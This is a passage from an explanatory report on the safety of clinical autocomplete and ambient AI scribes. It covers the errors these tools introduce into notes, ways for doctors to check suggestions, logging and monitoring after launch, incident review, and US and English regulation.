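If a hospital required doctors to check every suggestion deliberately, the tool would be slower than typing. If they checked one accepted term in ten, the average saving would fall only from 0.9 seconds to 0.7, and it would disappear at 45%. Doctors could therefore check the dangerous terms properly and still save time, provided that those terms are a minority.

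The errors Zhou and colleagues found help show which terms those are. The software turned Rapamune, a drug that prevents transplant rejection, into verapamil, a heart drug, at the same dose. It cut a list of four allergies down to one. It added "no" to a sentence about a blocked bile duct, and wrote that a patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation "did agree" with it. In one note it dropped the instruction to take oxycodone, a strong opioid, only as needed, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

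Each of these errors changed a word or two and left a sentence that still read normally. Speech recognition has improved since 2016, but O'Kane and colleagues describe a recent case in which a system changed an orthodontic instruction for wearing a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

The following scheme applies the calculation to a clinical note. It is a proposal, and no hospital has tested it.

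| What the suggestion contains | Check before signing |
|---|---|
| A common symptom unrelated to the main complaint | Ordinary rereading |
| A diagnosis already in the record | Read the full name, not just the abbreviation |
| A new diagnosis, or one with an ambiguous abbreviation | Confirm the meaning and the reason for believing it |
| A drug or dose | Compare the name, amount and frequency with the drug list |
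| An allergy | Compare with the allergy record, and look for any that are missing |
| Left or right | Compare with the examination or scan |
| A negation, such as "no" or "denies" | Reread the whole sentence |

Chest pain is a common symptom, but wrongly recording "no chest pain" for a patient who may be having a heart attack is as dangerous as recording a wrong dose. The scheme therefore has to base the level of checking on the reason for the visit as well as the type of word. Drugs need strict checks because errors do more harm and may also be more frequent, given that the Boston tool was poor at ranking medications.

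Doctors already seem to check drugs more carefully than diagnoses or examination findings. In the dictated notes, the physicians' final review cut medication errors from 15 to 6, but cut errors in diagnoses only from 21 to 18 and left errors in physical examination findings at 15. These counts are small and include trivial mistakes, but they fit with *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, which lists medication doses, names and details of tests among the things clinicians often revise in ambient scribes' drafts. A hospital may get much of its drug checking without asking, but may have to press doctors harder to recheck diagnoses.

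Such a scheme should also cover omissions. In the California ratings, physicians gave the top severity score to a draft that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed, the same score they gave to a wrong instruction about the diabetes drug metformin. Clinicians can't find this kind of error if they start their check from the suggestion.

### Showing fewer suggestions

Clinicians have less to check when a tool makes fewer unnecessary suggestions. MedKnowts moved in this direction with a learned trigger that raised precision from 7% to 43%. In programming, *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) measured how often programmers dismissed a suggestion within 0.3 seconds, too fast to have read it. A fixed delay before each suggestion cut these quick dismissals from 8.7% to 1.3% of all rejections, and a delay that adapted to the programmer's behaviour cut them to 0.36%.

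A delay works better for suggested sentences shown in grey than for lists of terms. A list delayed by half a second appears after the clinician has typed about two more letters, so it saves less typing.

Another method is to predict whether the user will reject a suggestion and hide it if so. *When to Show a Suggestion* (2023) describes a system that does this each time a programmer pauses. The system hides a suggestion only if the probability of rejection meets a minimum set by the designers, so that it doesn't hide too many useful ones. In some cases it can decide before generating the suggestion, which also saves computing time.

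A filter that learns which suggestions people accept could backfire in clinical notes, because people accept plausible errors. It would hide clumsy suggestions but keep showing a fluent sentence with the wrong follow-up date. The doctor would waste less time, but a larger share of the remaining suggestions might need a careful check. To use such a filter for safety, a hospital would have to train it on whether suggestions were correct, which requires experts to label them.

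### Making suggestions easier to check

The Freiburg tool lets doctors accept a sentence one word at a time. Accepting a 12-word suggestion this way takes about 12 key presses, or 3 seconds, compared with 18 seconds to type it. The doctor can stop partway, for example between "six" and "months". But a doctor can press the key 12 times without reading, and the Freiburg trial didn't test whether accepting word by word led to fewer errors than accepting whole sentences.

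Marking machine text takes almost none of the doctor's time. The scribes who used MedKnowts liked its colours, which helped them skim a note and tell negated symptoms from real ones. It is less certain that marks make people check the text. The physicians who signed notes with blanks in them had ignored about as clear a mark as there is, and the confidence flags in the labelling experiment did not visibly change how many wrong codes people accepted.

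A mark may work better when it gives the doctor a specific fact. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied a visual aid in the ordering system that steered doctors away from duplicate orders without interrupting them. Accidental duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology. They did not change significantly for medications, the category that matters most, so even a good passive mark may fail there. The closest equivalent in a note would be to show "not in this patient's record" beside a new diagnosis, instead of a general label for AI text.

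Doctors ask for links to the source more often than any other safeguard, but the links probably help less than doctors expect. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. They took 9.45 minutes and got 86.7% of answers right with the summary, compared with 10.30 minutes and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

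The physicians said they valued the references, though some disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them. Every summary had references, so the study can't show what the references added. For 69.5% of the questions, physicians with a summary relied on it alone.

MedKnowts made checking quicker by letting users click a passage from an old note to open the whole note. Users did this 24 times in a month, and the most experienced scribe made 21 of those clicks. People evidently don't follow links by default, so a safety case shouldn't count a link as a check unless the hospital has measured how often doctors open it.

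A link can also support a false statement if the source is wrong, and it doesn't reveal omissions, which *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes as harder to detect than invented content. Links may be most useful when one is missing. If the Freiburg tool proposed a follow-up date but found no entry to link it to, the doctor would know that the date was a guess.

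### Blocking suggestions and forcing confirmation

A hospital can switch suggestions off in fields where an error would be dangerous, such as allergies or doses. The doctor then types the entry, which takes longer. On the figures above, typing leaves 1% of terms wrong, compared with 1.4% for unchecked suggestions and 0.4% for checked ones. Blocking suggestions is therefore safer only if doctors can't be relied on to check them. The error rates with and without suggestions are equal when doctors miss half of the wrong suggestions.

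For drugs, a more structured tool may work better than both. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* reports a randomised user test in which doctors' orders contained errors in 28.3% of cases with the usual system and 6.6% with a tool that starts from the condition the drug is for. The test covered 240 orders and no notes, but it suggests that the dose in a note should come from the prescribing system, where the hospital has already checked it, and not from a language model.

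Forced confirmation is the best-studied safeguard, though the studies concern orders placed for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a trial by Adelman and colleagues that randomly assigned clinicians to an unchanged ordering screen or one of two modified screens. The first modified screen showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a click, which cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%. The second made the clinician type in the patient's initials, gender and age, which cut the odds by 41%. Typing probably works better because it makes the clinician think about the patient, while clicking soon becomes a habit.

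Retyping is also slower. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, it took 6.6 seconds per ordering session in Adelman's trial. In the emergency department that the article describes, it took 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system well.

Suppose 1.4% of unchecked suggestions leave an error, and retyping a drug name or a side of the body takes 6.6 seconds and removes 41% of those errors. Retyping would be worthwhile when avoiding an error is worth more than 6.6 / (0.014 × 0.41), or about 1,150 seconds (19 minutes), of the clinician's time. That rules it out for symptoms but not for an opioid dose.

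Green and colleagues added a confirmation screen with a 2.5-second delay at the start of each ordering session and compared the periods before and after, as The Hospitalist (2015) explains. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders in five New York emergency departments fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and that averting each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. That is 5,400 seconds, 27 times the threshold for the 2-second check. The figure is high mainly because the errors were already rare, so physicians confirmed a great many correct patients for each wrong one. That much time may still be justified for wrong-patient orders, which can kill, but few mistakes in a note would justify it.

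A passive design sometimes achieves a similar aim. In a study of 2.6 million orders, *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, wrong-patient orders were significantly less common when the record showed the patient's photograph, and clinicians spent no extra time. Clinicians weren't randomly assigned, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. Other kinds of error also need their own cues, since a photograph of a patient with multiple sclerosis would not reveal that "MS" has the wrong code.

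### A second reader

The remaining option is for someone else to read the note, as senior physicians did with every letter in Freiburg. If each review took one minute (an assumption), the 15,615 letters in that trial would have required about 260 hours of senior physicians' time. The clinic was already doing these reviews for other reasons, but a hospital that added them to make autocomplete safe would probably lose more time than the tool saves.

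The Freiburg trial counted reviews rather than errors, so it is also unclear how much a second reader catches. An error that looks right to one doctor tends to look right to another, which makes a second review less effective. If the junior and the senior each miss 20% of wrong suggestions, the share that gets past both is 4% if their misses are unrelated and 20% if the senior misses everything the junior missed.

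The transcriptionists did so well partly because they had the recording. A senior physician who reads only the letter can notice that a six-month review is odd after eye surgery, but can't know that the junior and the patient agreed on two weeks. To know that, the senior would need to see the patient, or at least read what the junior recorded about the decision before the software suggested anything. Neither reader catches many such errors because each reasonably assumes that the other had the facts.

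A hospital could limit the extra reading by sending a second reader only the riskiest notes, such as those with a new high-risk drug, an unusual follow-up plan or an inexperienced author. The physician in Seoul who left the splint in the record was the most junior of the six. One person is weak evidence that junior doctors need more checking, but junior doctors also wrote the letters in Freiburg.

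## Monitoring a system in use

After launch, doctors get used to autocomplete, the supplier updates it and the patients change, so checks that worked in testing may stop working. To notice this, a hospital needs to know what the tool suggested and what doctors did with each suggestion. Signed notes don't show this, because an accepted term looks the same as a typed one.

### What to log

If a colleague found mitral stenosis in the record of the woman with multiple sclerosis, an investigator would need these log entries to work out how it got there.

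| Log entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, vocabulary and settings | Could other patients have the same error? |
| Patient data the tool used | Was the wrong disease already in her record? |
| Suggestion shown, with the rest of the list in order | Was multiple sclerosis on the list? |
| Action taken | Did the doctor pick the term, or did software match it later? |
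| Time to accept | Could the doctor have read it? |
| Signed text | Did the error survive rereading? |
| Later correction, with author and date | Has anyone already noticed? |
| Label created, and where software copied it | Which other systems now hold the code? |

A doctor who accepts a suggested term a tenth of a second after it appears can't have read it, but a longer time to accept doesn't show that the doctor checked the term. A doctor who took ten seconds may have been answering a nurse's question.

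*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format, MedLog, that can hold most of these entries. The software opens a record when the model starts running and adds to it later, so the log includes even failed runs, and the same record can include a correction made months afterwards. The researchers tried the format on four systems, none of which helped people write notes. The largest produced 2.9 million records in eight months.

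Autocomplete would produce fewer than that. If doctors accept 4.4 terms per note and want 43% of list openings (figures from two versions of the Boston tool), the list opens about 10 times per note, or roughly 560,000 times a year in a department with 55,000 visits.

To protect privacy, MedLog can store references to patient data instead of copies. This only works if the hospital keeps earlier versions of the data. Otherwise, if someone corrects the drug list the next day, the reference will lead the investigator to a list that the tool never used. The log also records how each doctor works. Doctors who think managers will judge them on how quickly they accept suggestions may wait a second before pressing the key, which would make the recorded times useless.

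Some products don't supply the information needed for monitoring. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial ambient scribes in *One note in three* and could not get a version number for any of them. Greene reports in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, doesn't keep the audio its scribe records. That protects patients' privacy, but a reviewer can't later listen to what the patient said.

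### Equal acceptance, unequal safety

A high acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions are good or that doctors have stopped reading them before accepting them. In an invented example, two wards use the same inline tool.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong suggestions among them | 20 | 20 |
| Suggestions accepted | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong suggestions left in signed notes | 2 | 14 |
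| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| Pass-through rate | 10% | 70% |

Ward B puts seven times as many errors in its notes, but wrong suggestions are so rare that they barely affect the acceptance rate.

To measure the pass-through rate, reviewers have to find the wrong suggestions that doctors rejected as well as the ones they accepted. Rejected suggestions don't appear in the notes, so reviewers have to sample from the log. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong suggestions. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, reviewers must check about 5,000 to find that many.

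Measures of agreement between people and software have the same weakness. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system for monitoring radiology software, tested in simulation at two NHS sites, that tracks agreement between radiologists and the software as a sign of automation bias. But agreement rises both when radiologists stop looking for themselves and when the software improves.

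### What clinicians' edits reveal

Few edits can likewise mean that the drafts contained few errors or that clinicians missed many. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, researchers at a Californian health system classified 713 edits to 200 notes drafted by ambient scribes. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and related orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses, with some edits counted in several categories. Changes of terminology or style were much less common.

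The researchers didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. The study therefore shows where clinicians make changes, which may not be where the errors are. None of its 11 categories was for allergies, and only 18 of the 314 note sections were physical examinations. Fox and colleagues found many errors in allergies, and two of the scribes they tested recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. A hospital that audited only the most heavily edited parts of its notes could miss both problems.

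Clinicians also edit for reasons other than accuracy. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the same health system. Twenty-six mentioned editing to make notes more professional or easier to review, 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence, and only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the patient later turned out to have it.

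Other edits add facts that the software could not have known, such as a test result that arrived after the draft. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters from the scribe company Abridge and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. Counting every edit as a model error would therefore make the model look worse than it is. In an experiment with simulated edits to discharge summaries, training models on the raw edits also made them produce more unsupported statements, but filtering out the unsuitable edits largely prevented this.

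In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their drafts, compared with 9.0% across all specialties. But they gave a perfect safety score to all 26 drafts they rated. They seem to have been rewriting good drafts to suit their own preferences, although the edit figures cover only 21 notes, which may not be among the 26 they rated.

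Individual habits vary just as widely. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies 28 of 207 clinicians as heavy editors. On average, they removed about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors. If a few of them left, a hospital's edit rate would fall without any change in the software or in how carefully anyone checked the notes. Comparing clinicians with their own past behaviour is therefore more useful, and a sudden change is a reason to look at their notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes for this purpose.

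Edits can also leave labels out of date. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that clinicians add expressions of doubt more often than they remove them when editing. The published Boston labelling rule ignores such expressions, so a label would still record a diagnosis as fact after a clinician had added doubt.

### What hospitals and developers monitor

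Published monitoring programmes mostly cover ambient scribes and radiology software, and many rely on users to report problems. Kaiser Permanente ran a 10-week pilot in 2024 that covered 63,000 patient encounters. Clinicians gave star ratings for 14% of them, and about 600 encounters (7% of those rated) received one or two stars. Two staff members read more than 3,600 comments, and clinicians completed 1,252 questionnaires about note quality, in which thoroughness scored lowest. However, about 54,000 encounters had no rating, and clinicians could only mark a note down for errors they had noticed.

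*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer Canvas Medical tracks clinicians' feedback, technical failures, processing time and cost for its ambient scribe. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% of feedback to 30%. The fall is encouraging, and the team fixed specific faults, such as the scribe recording a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. But these are shares of only 107 comments, so the fall could also reflect users who had stopped reporting errors.

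The company's testing before each release is stronger. The company scored seven versions of the scribe on the same 823 cases, using criteria that clinicians spent 919 hours writing. Testing each additional version cost only about $3,600.

*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six published evaluations of ambient scribes in real use. Five systematically measured time and satisfaction, but none reported a structured comparison of machine-written and human-written notes. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for changes in performance. Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* warns that user feedback and reports of harm often miss a slow decline in performance.

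A radiology department described in *State of the AI* offers a more useful model for a safety case. Since spring 2024, it has written a monitoring plan, including a hazard analysis, for each algorithm. It uses the monitoring results to improve its estimates of how likely each hazard is.

### An audit of suggestions, notes and labels

Reviewers can measure unreported errors by comparing the raw suggestion, the signed note and the source data. The following design is a proposal.

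1. Draw a random sample of suggestions from the log, including rejected ones.
2. Have a reviewer decide from the source data whether each suggestion was right, before seeing what the doctor did with it.
3. Compare it with the signed note to see whether the error survived.
4. Check the label for the right meaning, the right person, and any negation or doubt.
5. Draw a separate random sample of signed notes, some written without the tool, and look for important facts that are missing.

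Random samples contain few of the most dangerous entries, so reviewers should also sample drugs, allergies, sides of the body, follow-up dates and ambiguous abbreviations. They should take a separate additional sample of labels and count selected and matched labels separately.

The hospital must then weight each group's error rate by its share of accepted suggestions. Suppose 10% of accepted suggestions are high-risk, and reviewers find 10 errors in 500 of those and 2 errors in 500 others. The error rates are 2% and 0.4%, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.4%, or 0.56%. Without weighting, it would appear to be 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

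The source data are often incomplete because nobody recorded the conversation. In those cases, the reviewer can ask the doctor the same day. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating, usually on the day of the visit, but most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. A hospital that wants reliable answers should probably set aside time for doctors to give them.

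Reviewers also need a fixed written standard, because the standard can affect the result more than the software does. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes and used AI models to check the notes for errors. The models confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when instructed to reject any doubtful finding, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Neither figure is the true share of genuine errors. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the strict check, but also judged nine rejected findings to be genuine. If a hospital changes its reviewers or its instructions, it should have the reviewers rescore some old notes before concluding that the tool has got better or worse.

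An audit that ends when the clinician signs the note does not track what happens to errors afterwards. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors into later notes, referrals, orders and disease registries. A hospital could do this on a small scale by checking, six months after each audit, whether the wrong labels it found had been corrected or had spread.

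### Planting errors on purpose

Pass-through rates can be measured with less work by planting errors in fictional cases. If 30 doctors each work through a set of cases containing four planted errors in total, the exercise provides 120 wrong suggestions, more than reviewers would find in 5,000 real suggestions. The estimate is less precise than one from 120 independent errors, because one careless doctor affects four results. Doctors who know they are in an exercise will probably check more carefully than usual, so the measured rate is best treated as a lower limit.

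Planting errors in live care would give a more realistic figure, but it is hard to justify because the hospital would be deliberately showing false information to someone treating a patient. Software could remove the planted error before the doctor signed the note, but by then the doctor might already have ordered a test or told a nurse about the false diagnosis. A missing allergy is worse, since it can cause harm before anyone signs the note. Doctors who knew about the practice might also waste time wondering whether a strange but correct suggestion had been planted. A hospital can instead study the errors its tool already makes in live care and use invented ones only for training.

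### How performance drifts

Drift is a change in performance after launch, and it can have causes outside the software. For example, the Boston tool can't suggest a new drug until someone adds it to the vocabulary or doctors have written it often enough for the next version to include it. Until then, a doctor who types the drug's first letters sees only older drugs with similar names.

Template changes that look harmless can do damage. Renaming the field "Pressure Measurement", for example, could make the Freiburg model misread a value that a doctor would still understand. New staff bring different abbreviations and may trust the tool more or less than their predecessors. Workload also matters, and TechTarget reports a concern that the expected time savings will lead to heavier workloads and leave clinicians less protected time to review AI notes.

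Model updates can have the largest effect on a system's performance. In tests by Shah and colleagues, three rounds of changes to prompts and data structure left the median score at about 84%, and then newer models raised it to about 95%. A bad update could presumably lower the score just as abruptly.

Logs can also reveal problems that testing missed. Noori and colleagues used logs to study a model that warned of organ failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest blood test got older, so it rated patients as safer because nobody had tested them recently. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it excluded times with missing measurements. An autocomplete tool could make a similar mistake, such as treating an empty allergy field as no allergy.

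### Retesting and alarms

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before launch, with baseline figures, alert thresholds, named staff and criteria for returning to an earlier version. The rules for autocomplete might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or vocabulary | Rerun all test cases, then release to one department first |
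| Changed template or field | Rerun the cases that use it |
| New drug | Check that the list finds it, and which names appear above it |
| New group of doctors | Run the planted-error exercise and audit their first month separately |
| Sudden change in acceptance, acceptance time or editing | Audit a sample of the suggestions behind it |
| Serious error in a signed note | Investigate, and search for other cases the same day |
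| Data from the wrong patient, or a serious error that recurs | Switch off the affected function until someone has fixed the cause |

Suppliers don't always announce updates. The hospital can detect unannounced ones by running the same few dozen fictional cases every night and comparing the results. A term list should give identical results until someone changes it, but a language model may vary its wording, so its results should be compared on facts such as doses and dates.

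Choosing an alarm threshold means balancing false alarms against missed increases in errors. Suppose reviewers check 200 accepted suggestions a month, 1% are normally wrong, and five or more errors trigger an alarm. Chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 5% of months, or about once every year and a half. If the true error rate triples, the alarm has a 72% chance of going off in the first month, but if the rate only doubles, the chance is 37%.

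A slow rise in errors shows up sooner in a running total of each month's excess over the expected number. Noori and colleagues used this method to track whether the Swiss model worked equally well for men and women. Their total briefly crossed its warning line in February 2026, and they think small patient numbers were the likely reason. The hospital should therefore investigate an alarm before concluding that the tool has failed. If the possible harm is serious, it can switch the tool off in the meantime.

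### Incident reports and switching off

In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) adapt the meetings in which surgeons review deaths and complications to problems with AI tools. The clinician who finds a problem reports what the tool produced, what it should have produced, what happened next and how the problem was discovered. Investigators then add the software version, the logs and the data the tool used. Reviewers classify the event in four steps and make someone responsible for the remedy.

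For the woman with multiple sclerosis, the *trigger* might be an ambiguous abbreviation and the *mechanism* a list that put the wrong disease first. The *clinical pathway* would be an unnecessary heart scan, and the *corrective action* might be to require the full name for "MS". Reviewers blame neither the doctor nor the software alone, which should make people more willing to report mistakes. If the logs are missing, reviewers still proceed and treat the missing logs as a fault to correct.

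The method is sensible but largely untested. Two of its designers applied it to five illustrative cases and agreed on every classification. They acknowledge that clinicians are more likely to report an error when they realise that AI was involved. This is a particular problem for autocomplete because a wrong term in a signed note looks like an ordinary typing mistake. Staff who investigate any wrong diagnosis or drug in a note should check the suggestion log, even if the error report doesn't mention AI.

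*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, depending on the risk. With autocomplete, the hospital can often switch off suggestions for one type of term or one department and let doctors type instead. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee. They also need to know that hiding the suggestion list may not stop the software that labels typed text, which could keep adding wrong codes unseen.

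### Correcting notes already affected

After a faulty tool is switched off, staff still have to find and correct the notes it affected. Suppose an update wrongly put mitral stenosis at the top of the list of suggestions for "MS" and ran for nine days before anyone noticed. A department with 55,000 visits a year would have treated about 1,360 patients in that time. A good log would let staff find the notes in which a doctor accepted the term from that version, perhaps 40 of them, and check those first. Otherwise, they would have to check every "MS" in the notes of all 1,360 patients.

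For each affected patient, someone who knows the case should confirm the diagnosis and add a dated correction that leaves the original text visible, since other people may have acted on it. Staff then need to correct the code in the problem list, the bill and any registry, and tell colleagues outside the hospital who received the note. If the error could have affected the patient's care, staff should tell the patient. They also need to search the text of later notes, because the suggestion log will not show when a doctor copied the old paragraph forward. None of these searches will find a fact that a doctor left out because the tool never suggested it.

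The corrected record must also reach the autocomplete tool. If the correction reads "mitral stenosis entered in error", the Boston tool's published negation rule will miss it, so the software will count it as another mention of the disease and suggest mitral stenosis again at her next visit. Hospital staff have to remove the wrong code from the history that the tool reads, then type "m" in a test copy of the woman's record to check whether the tool still suggests the disease.

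## Who must assure safety, and who answers for an error

In most places, a tool needs no outside approval if it only helps a doctor write down a term the doctor already had in mind. It may need approval if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment, because software intended for that purpose can be a medical device.

| | Offers a term the doctor has begun to type | Suggests a diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|
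| United States | Usually no federal review | A device, unless it meets all four conditions for exempt decision support |
| England | Maker and hospital must each write a safety case | The same, and probably a medical device too |
| European Union | Usually outside device law | Usually a device that an outside body must assess |
| Australia | Usually outside device law | Usually a device that must be on the national register |

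Autocomplete is hard to place in this table because one tool can do both things in a single sentence.

### Where US device law begins

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress removed several kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a device. Two of these exemptions matter for autocomplete.

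One covers software that stores, transfers or displays patient records, provided that it isn't intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. The other covers decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
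4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the purpose of this condition, which is that the professional should not rely primarily on the software.

The Boston term list probably fits the exemption for records. The case isn't clear-cut, because its network analyses the patient's history, but it does so only to predict what the doctor will write. If a company sold the same list as a way to catch diagnoses that doctors had missed, the list would become decision support and would have to meet all four conditions. It would have trouble meeting the last, because a doctor can see that a condition is in the old notes but not that the network ranked dementia highly because the triage note contained the word "son".

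The Freiburg tool would be a harder case if an American clinic bought it. It saves the doctor from copying when it fills in a foreign body already recorded in the findings, but when it completes "we will see the patient again in" with an interval nobody has entered, it in effect recommends a treatment plan without giving a basis for it. The company could still sell the product as a writing aid, which would probably keep it out of FDA review because device law depends largely on intended use. That test is unsatisfactory here, since the doctor reads the same grey words however the company describes the product.

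The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. The new version relaxes this where only one option is clinically appropriate. That could help an autocomplete tool that shows a single continuation, but when the tool suggests a follow-up interval, more than one interval is often reasonable.

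The chest X-ray prototype would fail the first condition because, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software that processes a medical image can't use this exemption. The prototype would therefore probably be a device, even though it only produces text for a report.

Labels cause a different problem. Suppose a patient is wrongly coded as having mitral stenosis, and the code sets off an alert recommending a heart scan. The FDA's conditions apply to the alert software, which may explain its recommendation clearly by stating that the patient has mitral stenosis and that the guideline recommends a scan. A doctor can review that reasoning and still be misled, because the error is in the code. Such codes can also come from another hospital. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to federal certification, required record systems to be able to trigger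 decision support when a patient's problems, medications and allergies arrive in a referral summary.

In practice, the FDA has left most documentation tools alone. Most ambient scribes, for example, operate without specific FDA oversight because they often count as administrative tools (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025, *Beyond human ears*). The new guidance doesn't settle the matter. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, but the text never specifically mentions AI (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Gonzalez and Newberger also found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

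### The federal rules that are about to end

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals that treat Medicare patients need a certified system to avoid payment cuts, and 99% of hospitals reported having one in 2024. ONC's rules therefore affect almost every American hospital, including those whose software the FDA never examines.

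Two of these rules concern the safety of suggestions. One required developers to supply a "model card" with any predictive decision support tool in a certified system, and to assess and manage the tool's risks. The card had to cover the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and testing on outside data, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The other rule, on "safety-enhanced design", required developers to test certain finished functions with users and report the results.

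ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) describes the final rule, HTI-5, which ONC published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It dropped the model cards and the risk-management duty as planned. Developers must still attest that they follow safety-enhanced design, but they no longer have to run the final user tests or report on them. The requirement for a quality management system stays.

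The direct effect on autocomplete may be small. A tool that only suggests words might never have counted as predictive decision support, and the user tests focused on functions such as drug ordering rather than note writing. But hospitals lose a standard source of facts that a safety case needs, particularly what data a model was trained on and where its developer knew it failed.

A hospital can still ask for those facts before it buys. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software contracts, because many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. For autocomplete, the contract should at least cover test results, notice of updates and access to the suggestion log. The hospital needs the last two for much of the monitoring that would reveal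 a fault.

Federal requirements could return. ONC has indicated it may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The government could propose that rule before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether it would include new transparency requirements.

States can add their own duties. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use it. Picking "htn" from a list probably doesn't count as using AI for diagnosis, but accepting a diagnosis suggested in grey text may. The law requires review, but a doctor's signature doesn't show how carefully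 they checked the note.

### England: two safety cases and no licence

England comes closest to requiring what a careful hospital would do anyway. The standard DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, and keep a *hazard log*, a running list of hazards with their causes, controls and remaining risk. The safety case draws on this log.

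For the Boston term list, the two logs might contain the following entries, which are invented.

| | Maker's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor selects mitral stenosis for a patient with multiple sclerosis | The same, in this emergency department |
| Cause | Both diseases match "MS" | Neurology and cardiology patients share the department, and locum doctors don't know the tool |
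| Control | The list shows the full name of each disease | Staff switch off the abbreviation "MS" and train locums |
| Evidence | User tests with planted errors | An audit of local labels |
| Left to others | The doctor checks the note | Nothing, unless the hospital also relies on the doctor |

The maker and the hospital need separate hazard logs because some hazards depend on local conditions that the maker can't know about, such as locums who have had no training. The hospital also can't know how the software resolves an abbreviation unless the maker discloses it.

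The standards' guidance includes a matrix that combines severity and likelihood into a risk score from 1 to 5. A hazard of "considerable" severity and "medium" likelihood scores 3, which is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. If showing the full name lowers the likelihood to "low", the score falls to 2. People have to state their assumptions to use the matrix, but the score is no more reliable than their estimate of likelihood, and few makers of autocomplete can have good data on how often doctors pick the wrong line.

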